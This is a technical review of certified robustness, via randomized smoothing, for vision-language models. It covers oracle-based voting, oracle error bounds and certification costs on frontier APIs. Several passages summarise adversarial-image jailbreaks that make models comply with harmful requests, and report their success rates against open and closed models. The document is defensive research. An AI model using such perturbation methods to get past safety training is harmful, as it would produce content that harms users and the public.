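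Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their label certificates suit retrieval and classification with class vectors, and may not cover open-ended text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that certification fits individual perception components best, and that certifying the full path from image to generated text remains difficult. A bound on the features would limit the text only if there were a known limit on how much the language model's output changes when the features change, and ordinary language models have no useful limit of this kind. The alternative is to run the whole model on every noisy copy and certify its answers directly.

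## Certifying what a vision-language model answers

Certifying generated text directly is difficult because a vision-language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 pieces. Most chatbots also generate text with some randomness, so even an unchanged image can produce a different sentence each time. Usually no answer gets more than half of the votes, so the procedure returns no certified answer.

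### Sorting answers into classes

Seferis and colleagues solve this with an oracle, a second model that sorts the answers into a small number of classes. For content moderation, a language model labels each answer as harmful or harmless. For a robot, the classes are its possible commands, such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", and the oracle only has to correct typing errors. For free text, the oracle groups answers that mean the same thing:

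1. Add fresh noise to the image N times, keep the text prompt fixed, and let the model answer each time.
2. Store the first answer as a group with one vote.
3. For each later answer, ask the oracle whether it means the same as a stored answer. If it does, give that group a vote. Otherwise, store the answer as a new group.
4. Return the stored answer of the largest group, and put its votes through the Clopper-Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

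The harmful-or-harmless and robot versions fit the smoothing theorem well because the model and the oracle together form one base classifier, which maps every image to one of a few fixed classes.

The free-text version is less secure because its groups depend on which answers come first. "A dog on a lawn" might match both "a dog" and "an animal on some grass", although the oracle may not match those two with each other. The theorem requires a base classifier that stays fixed while the defender counts the votes. Seferis and colleagues prove their result for two kinds of answer and call the extension to more kinds "straightforward", but they don't address the dependence on order.

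The defender could fix this with a small change. A first batch of noisy copies would be used to choose a reference answer, and the oracle would then check only whether each answer from a fresh batch means the same as the reference. With the reference fixed, the model and oracle together form a fixed yes-or-no classifier, so the theorem applies. This procedure also takes one oracle call per answer, while the original may have to compare an answer with every stored group.

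### When the oracle makes mistakes

Let p be the true share of harmless answers under noise, q the share that the oracle labels harmless, and e the oracle's error rate. Seferis and colleagues assume that the oracle is equally likely to misjudge a harmless answer and a harmful one. An answer then gets the label "harmless" if it is harmless and judged correctly, or harmful and judged wrongly:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

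Solving for p gives

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

In practice, q is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound from the vote count. Suppose q = 0.90, e = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. Ignoring the oracle's errors gives a radius of 0.64. The correction raises p to 0.944 and the radius to 0.80. The radius increases because most answers are harmless, so most of the oracle's mistakes take votes away from "harmless". Here, the oracle wrongly labels 4.7% of all answers as harmful and only 0.3% as harmless.

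The correction is risky because, for a given q, a higher error rate produces a larger radius. With q = 0.90, an error rate of 10% would give p = 1 and an infinite radius. A defender therefore can't safely use an upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is 2% and the defender enters 5% to be cautious, the formula gives a radius of 0.80 when the correct one is 0.69. Seferis and colleagues also prove that q itself is a valid lower bound for p whenever the error rate e is below one half. Using q without the correction is safer, but it still relies on symmetric errors.

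Real errors are unlikely to be symmetric. The oracle in the experiment receives only the answer, without the question or the image, so it may miss harm that depends on context. Errors also tend to repeat, because the model may give nearly the same reply to most noisy copies, and an oracle that misclassifies that reply once will probably do so thousands of times. An oracle with a 5% error rate on a benchmark could therefore be wrong about almost every answer to one particular request.

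If the oracle mislabels at most a share e of the answers, but every error could be a harmful answer labelled "harmless", p is only guaranteed to be at least q − e. In the example, this lower bound is 0.85, which reduces the radius to 0.52. The bound holds for any number of classes. The table compares the assumptions, with q = 0.90 and σ = 0.5.

| What the defender assumes about the oracle | Lower bound on p | Radius | What stays the same within it |
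|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric errors at a rate of exactly 5% | 0.944 | 0.80 | most answers are harmless |
| Symmetric errors at an unknown rate below 50% | 0.90 | 0.64 | most answers are harmless |
| At most 5% of answers misjudged, in any direction | 0.85 | 0.52 | most answers are harmless |
| Nothing | none | 0.64 | the oracle labels most answers harmless |

The last row requires no assumption because it guarantees only that the oracle's majority verdict stays the same, not that the verdict is correct. This guarantee holds even if the attacker gets the model to write text that confuses the oracle.

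A defender who wants a guarantee about actual harm has to measure the oracle's error rate on the answers for the image being certified. If people read 300 of those answers, chosen at random, and agree with the oracle every time, its error rate is below 2.3%, with a failure probability of 0.001. The radius in the example is then 0.58. This check seems practical for auditing a few important cases, but not for a live service.

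### How firmly LLaVA refuses

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on 40 requests that a model should refuse. In the attack they wanted to prevent, someone sends such a request with an image, which can be unrelated to the request, and alters the pixels until the model complies. The model was LLaVA 1.6 with seven billion parameters, and the oracle was Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion. They used σ = 0.5, a failure probability of 0.001 and up to 10,000 noisy copies per request.

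With 100 copies, the average certified radius was about half of its value with 10,000 and about 60% of its value with 1,000, so 1,000 copies kept roughly five-sixths of the radius with 10,000. The scaling law predicts similar shares, 49% for 100 copies and 88% for 1,000. Certified accuracy, here the share of requests with a certified harmless verdict, was about 15% lower with 80 to 100 copies than with 10,000. At this noise level, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.6 with 10,000.

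The law also held for other noise levels, for images that matched the requests, and for Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters. Llama's vote shares were closer to 1, which Seferis and colleagues attribute to its stronger safety training.

One of the plotted requests failed to certify because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers under noise. A few noisy copies were enough to predict this, so a defender could skip the rest of the computation. The same votes might well have been enough to certify the verdict "harmful".

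On four A100s, the procedure took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. The time hardly changes up to 50 copies because the GPUs can process about that many in parallel. A busy service would normally use that capacity for other users' requests, as Seferis and colleagues acknowledge. Added across the four GPUs, the time was 11 seconds for 100 copies and two and a half minutes for 1,000. At the same rate, 10,000 would take 25 GPU-minutes.

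Seferis and colleagues describe this as provably defending against recent attacks. But they report certified radii and don't test how often attacks succeed against the smoothed system. A radius of at most 1.6 is also much smaller than the perturbations used in many attacks.

### What a denoiser would add

The experiment used no denoiser, so LLaVA read the noisy images directly. LLaVA can still refuse a harmful request in this setting because the request is in the text, which has no noise. The oracle would also count a useless reply, such as a description of coloured dots, as harmless. The results therefore don't show that LLaVA could still answer questions about the picture.

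Even light noise causes some damage. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, added noise with σ = 0.1 and measured answer quality and the share of toxic replies to provocative prompts. They also fine-tuned each model's image encoder on safety examples and noisy images, which took about three hours on one A100. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answer quality, clean image | Noisy image | Noisy, after fine-tuning | Toxic replies, clean image | Noisy image | Noisy, after fine-tuning |
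|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 8 billion parameters | 59.9 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 57.2 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7 billion | 33.0 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13 billion | 26.7 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 34.8 | 44.1 | 16.5 |

Noise made all three models less helpful and more likely to produce toxic text. This matters for smoothing because the defender adds the noise on purpose. Fine-tuning reduced the share of toxic replies. The share fell on clean images too, so part of the reduction came from the safety examples. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the training noise went only up to σ = 0.15. At that level, 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 0.48.

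Wang and colleagues also tried cleaning noisy images with the 2021 ImageNet diffusion model. MiniGPT-4's share of toxic replies was 44.1% before cleaning and 44.3% after. This result may not apply to denoised smoothing, because the denoiser's settings didn't match the noise. The images had noise of about 0.12, and the cleaning method added more, for a total of about 0.15. It then ran the diffusion model from timestep 50, which corresponds to only about 0.09. Denoised smoothing chooses a timestep that matches the noise level, so it should remove much more noise.

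Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They smoothed LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that reads a user's image and text and replies "Safe" or "Unsafe". Because the reply is a single word, counting the votes requires no oracle. They put a denoiser in front of the model, following the 2022 pipeline, and tested it on memes whose image and text are harmless separately but hateful together. They selected only memes that the unsmoothed model flagged. With noise on the image alone, accuracy was 92% to 95% at σ = 0.5 and 89% to 92% at σ = 1.0.

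Those are small losses for such heavy noise, and Delattre and colleagues consider them consistent with the use of a denoiser. They didn't run the same test without one, so the denoiser's exact contribution is unknown. A certificate with 10,000 copies took about 156 seconds on one H100, a newer data-centre GPU than the A100. That is roughly a tenth of the GPU time LLaVA 1.6 would need at the rate above. The difference seems to be mainly because the model writes one word instead of a whole answer and runs on a faster GPU.

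Their certified radii aren't comparable with the others here because they don't use a majority vote. The smoothed filter flags a post if the share of "Unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold τ of 0.0046%, and the radius becomes

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

At σ = 1.0, the low threshold alone adds 3.9 to the radius, and the average certified image radius was 3.99. The drawback is a high risk of false alarms, since one "Unsafe" vote in 10,000 is enough to flag a harmless post. The main test set contained only unsafe memes, so it couldn't be used to measure this risk. Delattre and colleagues also extend the certificate to cover attackers who both change the image and append a few word pieces to the text. This extension raises the time to about 500 seconds.

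For LLaVA 1.6, a denoiser would add little to the running time. A pass through the ImageNet diffusion model takes about 23 milliseconds on an A800, while each LLaVA answer took about 150 milliseconds of GPU time. Processing 1,000 copies would therefore take about 44 seconds instead of 38. Denoising would probably improve accuracy only slightly for refusals, which depend mainly on the text, and more for questions about the image. Nobody has measured either improvement with a certificate.

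A diffusion denoiser seems to help protect vision-language models from adversarial images, though without a certificate. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add noise to a suspicious image a little at a time until the image features hardly change from one step to the next, then remove the noise with a diffusion model. In tests with three vision-language models, this protected captions and answers to visual questions better than earlier defences.

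Fu and colleagues also prove that enough noise restores the original class. Their condition, the same as in ordinary smoothing, concerns the most likely class under noise. Their method draws only one noisy version of the image and takes no vote, so any single result can still be wrong. The proof also makes the unrealistic assumption that the classifier favours the right class at every noise level, even when the image is almost pure noise.

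### What the user receives

A certificate covers the result of the vote, but a chatbot user expects a reply. In the harmful-or-harmless version, the smoothed system returns only one of those two words, which Seferis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

A service could send the model's normal reply to the image as received, but the certificate doesn't cover that reply. The service could instead send the answer to one randomly chosen noisy copy. With p = 0.90, one in ten of those answers would be harmful even without an attack. An attack just inside the certified radius could raise that share to nearly half, because the theorem guarantees only that a majority of the answers are harmless.

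The threshold formula above can give a stronger guarantee for a randomly chosen reply. To keep at least 99% of the answers harmless under attack, the defender sets τ to 0.99 instead of one half, which shortens the radius by 2.33σ. At σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would then certify a radius of only 0.44. If 1% of the copies gave harmful answers, the defender would get no certificate.

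A service could also send an answer that the oracle has labelled harmless, but with a reliable oracle it could simply check the normal reply and block it if necessary. That takes one run of each model and no noise. For moderation, the certificate therefore seems more useful for measuring how firmly a model refuses than for protecting each conversation.

Smoothing is more useful when a wrong answer looks as acceptable as the right one. If a robot receives "base-forward" instead of "base-stop", the command is still valid, so no filter that reads only the command could detect the error. The vote also returns a command, which is what the robot needs. However, each certificate covers one image and one instruction, so a moving robot would need a new one for every decision. At LLaVA's speed, even 100 copies would take almost three seconds on four A100s, although short commands should be faster.

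In the free-text version, the user gets the stored answer of the winning group. The guarantee doesn't cover differences in meaning that the oracle ignores. If the oracle treats "a car is approaching" and "a red car is approaching fast" as the same, an attacker may be able to change the colour and speed in the answer without violating the certificate.

### Medical questions with a fixed set of answers

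Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to answer questions about medical images. One version writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer between two markers. For certification, a simple program extracts the final answer for each noisy copy, and the votes go through the usual formula. No oracle has to judge what the text means, so the certificate needs no correction for oracle error.

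The paper presents certified robustness as half of its defence, but it reports no certified radius or certified accuracy. Its main result, 84.45%, is the accuracy of the reasoning version under one attack. An ordinary fine-tuned model fell from about 95% to about 25% under the same attack. The improvement came from adversarial training, which doesn't ensure the consistent answers under Gaussian noise that a certificate requires.

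Pramana and colleagues note that certifying large vision-language models still takes a lot of computation. Written reasoning adds to this because their reasoning model can write up to 1,024 word pieces per answer, so a single certificate that uses 10,000 copies could require about ten million word pieces. Under attack, the reasoning version was only about two percentage points more accurate than the version that answers directly.

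The certificate would also not cover the model's reasoning. The model can give the same diagnosis for two noisy copies of an image but contradictory reasons for it, and both answers would count as votes for that diagnosis. A doctor who relies on the explanation would have no guarantee that it stays the same under attack.

### Noise and voting without a certificate

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar components to choose a complete reply. It makes nine noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.1 and runs the model on these and the original. A small language model turns each of the ten replies into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups. The user receives the reply closest to the centre of the larger group.

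They tested this with an adversarial image designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Across seven categories of request, the attack succeeded an average of 41.4% of the time against LLaVA 1.5 without the defence and 23.5% with it. For Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that was already much harder to attack, the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. The quality of ordinary answers changed little. These are useful gains for ten runs of the model, but they built the image to fool the undefended model. An attacker who optimised the image against the noise and the clustering might do better.

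SmoothGuard can't produce a certificate with so few copies. At a failure probability of 0.001, nine unanimous votes show only that the vote share is above 46%, which is less than the required majority. Drawing more copies wouldn't be enough, because the method forms new groups for every image and so has no fixed classes. It also always makes two groups, even when all the replies agree. If the attack works on most noisy copies, the larger group will contain the harmful replies, and the user will receive one of them.

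## What certification would cost on a frontier multimodal system

At late-2026 list prices, a short question about a one-megapixel photograph costs about two cents on the strongest public models. Certifying the answer with 10,000 noisy copies would cost about $200. The bill follows a simple formula:

price = N × (denoiser + model call + oracle call)

N is the number of noisy copies, and the oracle is the second model that sorts the answers into classes. None of the work covered here has certified a current frontier model, so the figures below are estimates.

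### The price of one certified answer

Providers charge by the token, which is a piece of text or a small patch of an image. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top general model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's strongest model. Anthropic's *Vision* guide counts each patch of 28 by 28 pixels as one token, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

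If the question and instructions take another 200 tokens and the model writes 200 tokens, including any hidden reasoning, the input costs 1.2 cents and the output 0.8 cents.

The oracle can be a much smaller model. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. With 300 input tokens and 20 output tokens per verdict, 10,000 verdicts cost $0.40, while the same verdicts from a frontier model would cost $32. The denoiser adds about $0.0003 per copy, assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour and one pass at this resolution takes about half a second.

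The table adds up all three parts. The mid-priced model is GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs $2 and $10 per million tokens according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The radius is the largest that a unanimous vote can certify at a failure probability of 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Frontier model | Frontier model at half price | Mid-priced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | $2.03 | $1.03 | $0.53 |
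| 1,000 | 2.46σ | $20 | $10 | $5.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | $203 | $103 | $53 |

The frontier model accounts for 98% of the cost of certification, so a better denoiser can raise accuracy but can hardly lower that cost. In the ResNet-50 pipeline, by contrast, the denoiser took 98% of the time. Seferis and colleagues consider the usual 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies infeasible for vision-language models. At 100,000 copies, certifying one answer would cost about $2,000.

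The half-price column applies to work that can wait. Anthropic's rate card for the previous generation of models listed batch processing at half price. OpenAI discounts GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% for background requests with a two-hour window and by 40% for those with an eight-hour window.

Caching helps when every copy comes with the same long text. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.2 has recently processed, a fortieth of the normal price. A 50,000-token policy manual in front of the image would add $4,000 to the cost of 10,000 copies without caching and about $100 with it. The image tokens don't get this discount because the noise makes every image different.

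Packing many noisy copies into one request would not avoid the cost. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images per request on most models but charges for each one. The model also analyses the images jointly, so the votes would no longer be independent and the smoothing theorem would not apply.

### Delay

Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the total compute unchanged. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) gives the model's output speed as 98 tokens a second, so a 200-token reply takes about two seconds. Allowing another second for sending and reading the image, 10,000 copies would take over eight hours if run one after another. If run 100 at a time, they would take five minutes, and 1,000 copies would take 30 seconds.

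A hundred parallel calls use about 33 denoised images a second, and producing images at that rate would take 12 to 28 GPUs. A single GPU would need one to two and a half hours to denoise 10,000 copies, so the denoiser can cause most of the delay even though running it costs only a few dollars.

According to Franzen, customers can also pay double the token price for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster. This would cut the time to write each reply to under a second and raise the price of a 10,000-copy certificate to about $400.

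### When each call includes long reasoning

The estimate of 200 output tokens is low for models that reason before they answer. According to TrustList, reasoning is always on in Fable 5.2, and the maximum output is 128,000 tokens. The next table changes only the output length.

| Output tokens per call | One call | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | Writing time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.02 | $20 | $200 | 2 seconds |
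| 2,000 | $0.09 | $92 | $920 | 20 seconds |
| 20,000 | $0.81 | $812 | $8,120 | 3.4 minutes |
| 128,000 | $5.13 | $5,132 | $51,320 | 22 minutes |

Parallel runs can't shorten the times in the last column, and the certificate is ready only when the slowest copy finishes. A customer can ask for less reasoning. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists effort settings from low to max. But the effort setting is part of the base classifier, so a certificate computed at low effort doesn't cover the model's answers at high effort.

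### Certifying a model through its public interface

In 2020, Salman and colleagues could certify the image services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai without access to the models' internals, because smoothing needs only a model's outputs. They sent each service 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, or 10,000 queries per service for each denoiser they tried. They used σ = 0.25 and counted only the top label.

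Salman and colleagues plot certified accuracy as curves but don't give the numbers. On all four services, smoothing with either kind of denoiser beat smoothing without one. The kind trained to preserve labels generally did best, even though it had learned from stand-in classifiers. Training it took 45 to 51 hours on four V100 GPUs.

The experiment used only 100 photographs and 100 copies of each. With 100 copies, the radius can't exceed about 0.37, and with 100 photographs, the standard error can reach five percentage points. Salman and colleagues chose 100 copies for budget reasons, and they could certify more images when they sent 1,000 copies to Azure. Repeating the experiment on a frontier model today would take 10,000 queries and cost only about $200.

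Frontier models put more hidden processing between the customer and the answer, but much of it doesn't affect the proof. The customer adds the noise and runs the denoiser before uploading, so anything the provider does afterward is part of the base classifier, which can be any fixed function. OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide describes several such steps. GPT-5.5 shrinks images that exceed a limit on size or number of patches, some older models cut images into 512-by-512-pixel tiles, and a low-detail setting reduces every image to 512 by 512 pixels. These steps may remove details the model needs, but they don't invalidate the certified radius.

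If a provider's filter refuses some of the noisy copies, ignoring those refusals can overstate the certified radius. For example, if the provider refuses 10% of the copies and 99% of the remaining answers are "dog", a customer who drops the refusals would calculate a radius of 2.33σ. But "dog" was the answer for only 89.1% of all copies, and another answer may account for up to 0.9%. With these figures, the full smoothing theorem guarantees that "dog" stays ahead of every other answer within 1.80σ. An attacker could still cause more refusals within that radius. To ensure that "dog" keeps a majority of all copies, the radius has to shrink to 1.23σ.

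A filter that reacts to earlier requests is a more serious problem, because the copies would no longer pass independently through one fixed function. A provider could plausibly have such a filter, since thousands of nearly identical images from one account may look like abuse.

Updating the model invalidates the certificate. If the update happens during sampling, the votes come from two different classifiers and the count is meaningless. Fixed version names reduce this risk, and TrustList reports that Anthropic won't retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. But a customer usually can't verify that the filters and hidden instructions around the model have stayed the same.

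### Noise at the attacker's resolution

The theorem covers changes to the image to which the defender adds noise. An attacker who uploads a one-megapixel photograph can alter any of its three million values, but the standard ImageNet denoiser works at 256 by 256 pixels. The defender can either shrink the photograph before adding noise or denoise it at full size.

Certifying a shrunken image takes less compute, and the guarantee can still apply to the original. If the defender reduces an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels per side by averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels, the averaging shortens any change to at most a quarter of its length. A certified radius of 0.5 on the small image therefore covers every change of up to 2.0 on the original. However, the larger radius allows only the same uniform shift per value, because the original has 16 times as many values and shifting all of them by the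 same amount produces a change four times as long.

The radius on the original image also depends on the shrinking method. If the method keeps only one pixel from each block of 16, the attacker can put the whole change into the kept pixels, and the radius is only 0.5.

Shrinking an image to 256 by 256 pixels reduces it to 100 tokens on Anthropic's scale, but the price of a call only falls from 2 cents to about 1, because the text and the reply cost the same as before. Shrinking also removes the fine detail that people often need a frontier model to read. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Ten-point type on that page is about 18 pixels tall, but shrinking the page to fit the denoiser would reduce it to about three pixels and probably make it illegible.

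Denoising at full size would preserve more detail. The ImageNet denoiser takes 23 to 55 milliseconds per copy at its usual size, and a one-megapixel image has about 15 times as many pixels. If the time grows in proportion, each copy would take 0.35 to 0.85 seconds, and 10,000 copies would cost $2 to $5 at the assumed rental price.

The true figure is probably higher. The denoiser's attention layers compare every position in the image with every other, so their computation grows with the square of the number of pixels, here by a factor of more than 200. If these layers take 5% of the time at the small size, a full-size pass would take about 26 times as long as a small one, instead of 15 times. Even then, the denoising would cost less than $10 per certificate.

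Accuracy is more uncertain than compute cost. The denoiser was trained on whole photographs at 256 by 256 pixels and may work poorly on an image four times as wide. Cutting the image into 16 tiles would keep each input at the training size, but a tile might contain only sky or fur, which gives the denoiser little context, and the seams between tiles could reduce the model's accuracy.

### Several images and video

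When a query contains several images that an attacker could have altered, the defender has to add noise to all of them. The radius then applies to the combined ℓ2 length of all the changes, whether the attacker concentrates them in one image or spreads them across several. With ten images altered equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 0.16 in each.

Adding images or video frames to a prompt doesn't require more noisy copies, but it makes each model call more expensive. For a prompt with ten one-megapixel images, a 10,000-copy certificate would cost about $1,150. For a minute of video at one frame per second, it would cost about $6,500, including $115 to $280 for the denoiser. Shrinking the frames to 256 by 256 pixels would reduce the total to about $600. If only one image comes from an untrusted source, the defender can add noise to that image alone, and caching may then reduce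 the cost of the others.

### Why falling prices help only in part

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that pace, costs would fall a thousandfold in about 2.7 years (13^2.7 ≈ 1,000). A 1,000-copy certificate at today's level of ability would by then cost about two cents in model calls, the same as one ordinary answer now.

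The estimate is fairly uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows steadily from the first rate to the second and then holds, the thousandfold fall still takes about 2.7 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, and at that rate the fall would take 3 to 4.3 years. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what real work costs.

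A certified answer costs 1,000 times as much as an uncertified one, however far prices fall. A competitor who skips certification can spend the same money on a stronger model, longer reasoning or a thousand times as many answers. Prices also fall largely because newer models match an older one's performance for less money. The price of the best available model falls much less, and the list price of Anthropic's top model fell by only 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Switching to a newer model also means computing new certificates.

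The cost of denoising may not fall as fast as the price of model calls. The denoiser is a specific network, so unless someone replaces it, the cost of running it falls only as fast as the price of computing, which Roodman and Bye find falls much more slowly. After a thousandfold fall in the price of model calls, 10,000 calls would cost 20 cents, while the denoising could still cost a dollar or more. Smaller denoisers would then be worth the effort again.

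### Every query, flagged queries or an offline audit

The price also depends on how many answers need a certificate. The table compares three uses for a hypothetical service that receives a million image queries a day and pays $20,000 for ordinary answers. Replies are short, and all prices are full frontier prices except for the audit, which runs at half price.

| Use | Certificates | Price with 1,000 copies | Price with 10,000 copies |
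|---|---|---|---|
| Every query | 1,000,000 a day | $20 million a day | $203 million a day |
| 0.1% of queries | 1,000 a day | $20,000 a day | $203,000 a day |
| Fixed test set | 1,000 per model version | $10,000 | $103,000 |

At these prices, certifying every query is too expensive for a general chatbot. A vote of 100 copies without a certificate would still cost $2 million a day. Replacing most of the certificates with a proxy such as ProxC, at 51 runs each, would cost about $1 million a day but would protect users only on average.

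Certifying only selected queries is more realistic. If the service certifies a share s of them, its costs rise by a factor of about 1 + s·N. With N = 1,000 copies, certifying one query in a thousand roughly doubles its costs.

The weak point is how the service selects images to certify. If a model flags suspicious images, an attacker can try to alter the pixels so that the image is neither flagged nor certified. It is safer to select by something the image can't influence, such as the size of a payment that depends on the answer. A $20 or even $200 certificate may be reasonable for a decision worth many thousands of dollars. The service would also need to limit certificates per account, because an attacker who can trigger certification at will can make each two-cent query cost $200.

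An offline audit is the easiest to fit within a compute budget. Delay hardly matters, the test images can have known correct answers, and stopping early on easy images could reduce the compute further. An audit of 1,000 images measures certified accuracy to within about three percentage points, which is enough to compare two model versions or two denoisers. But it certifies only the test images, and its radii don't apply to a service that answers each user with a single ordinary call.

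## Which attacks a certified radius covers and which it leaves out

Whether a certificate is worth $20 or $200 depends on which image changes its radius covers. Published attacks on vision-language models usually change the image far more than a smoothed model can certify, and some don't alter the pixels.

### The radius in grey levels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker moves every value by e grey levels, the change has length

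(e/255) · √150,528 ≈ 1.52 · e

Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker who changes only one colour value of one pixel can move it by up to half of its range. Turning one black pixel white moves three values by 1, a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is outside that radius.

Radii of 1.5 and 3.0, at the upper end of the 2022 ImageNet results, correspond to changing every pixel value by just under one and just under two grey levels. Researchers studying attacks that people aren't supposed to notice usually allow changes of 8 or 16 levels.

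Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used 16 grey levels as their smallest limit on pixel changes. With full access to the vision-language model MiniGPT-4, they altered a picture of a panda until the model became likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The altered picture also made the model comply with other harmful requests, such as those for disinformation or instructions for violence.

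In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash without access to their weights. They altered each image until its features in three open CLIP encoders were similar to those of an unrelated target image. The attack succeeded if the closed model then described the altered image much as it described the target.

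The table shows the greatest length each attack limit allows and the noise level at which a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies could certify that length. The fourth column shows the share of MiniGPT-4's answers that were harmful when Qi and colleagues asked it for attacks on identity groups. The last column shows the average success rate Yuan and colleagues achieved on 100 pairs of images.

| Change to every value | Greatest length | σ needed | Harmful answers, MiniGPT-4 | Success on closed models |
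|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 26.2% | – |
| 4 grey levels | 6.1 | 1.9 | – | 4.0% |
| 8 | 12.2 | 3.8 | – | 28.3% |
| 16 | 24.3 | 7.6 | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| 32 | 48.7 | 15.2 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 64 | 97.4 | 30.4 | 77.7% | – |
| No limit | 388 | 121 | 78.5% | – |

### Does smoothing provably stop these attacks?

Seferis and colleagues describe their smoothed LLaVA as provably defended against the kind of attack that Qi and colleagues introduced. The certificates may be valid, but they don't cover those attacks. The largest possible radius in the experiment, 1.6, amounts to about one grey level per value, and the smallest attack by Qi and colleagues can be 15 times as long. That attack would fit inside the radius only if it used less than 7% of its maximum length.

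Qi and colleagues had already raised this problem. They argue that the small limits on changes to the image assumed by certified defences "no longer apply", because someone who wants to jailbreak a model has no reason to hide the change from other people. In their version without a limit, the attack starts from random noise, so there is no original image whose answer a certificate could preserve.

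More noise would extend the certificate to larger changes, but it would also hide most of the image. Covering 16 grey levels takes σ = 7.6, at which a diffusion pipeline would multiply the image by 0.066 before passing it to the denoiser. At most a rough pattern of colours would survive, though a model might still refuse a harmful request from the text alone. Raising σ to 121 would in principle cover every possible image, but the model's output would then not depend on the image, and the defender could get the same result in one run by leaving the image out.

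Some real attacks fall inside the certified range, including the changes of length 0.5 that defeat many undefended classifiers. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes an attack meant to make a model's answers incoherent. When the attacker had full access to the model, changes of about 2.5 grey levels reliably made the model less certain of its next word. In a 224-by-224 image, such a change has a length of up to 3.9, just above the largest radius that σ = 1.0 can certify.

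Known attacks that make only small changes to an image rarely work against closed models. In the same experiments, the changes failed to transfer to models such as GPT-5.1, which described the original image accurately. The attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded only 4% of the time at 4 grey levels, a limit that allows changes of up to twice the largest length that σ = 1.0 can certify. A certificate therefore seems more useful for a public model than for a closed one, though better transfer attacks could change this.

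### Why the guarantee per value is so small

If an attacker moves every value in an image by 8 grey levels and the defender uses noise with σ = 1.0, each value moves by only 0.03 standard deviations of the noise, far too little to detect in one value. But a classifier can add up the evidence from all 150,528 values while their random noise largely cancels out. Across the whole image, the noisy copies of the original and of the attacked version are centred 12 standard deviations apart. The smoothing guarantee must hold for any base classifier, including one that combines the evidence this way, so for an image with d values, a certified radius of R protects against a shift of only R/√d in every value.

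Three papers from 2020 examined whether another kind of noise could do better than Gaussian noise. One of them, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, considered noise drawn independently for each value from the same distribution. For a broad class of such distributions, the guaranteed shift shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate Gaussian noise already achieves.

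*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* shows how the noise must grow with d, the number of values in an image. To guarantee, for any base classifier, that the prediction withstands a shift of up to ε in every value, the noise variance must grow at least in proportion to d · ε² in 99% of the values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* finds the same dependence on d for any method that only counts labels under random noise.

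These results limit what a defender can prove from votes alone. They don't show that every network is vulnerable to such changes, and a method that uses more information about the network could prove more.

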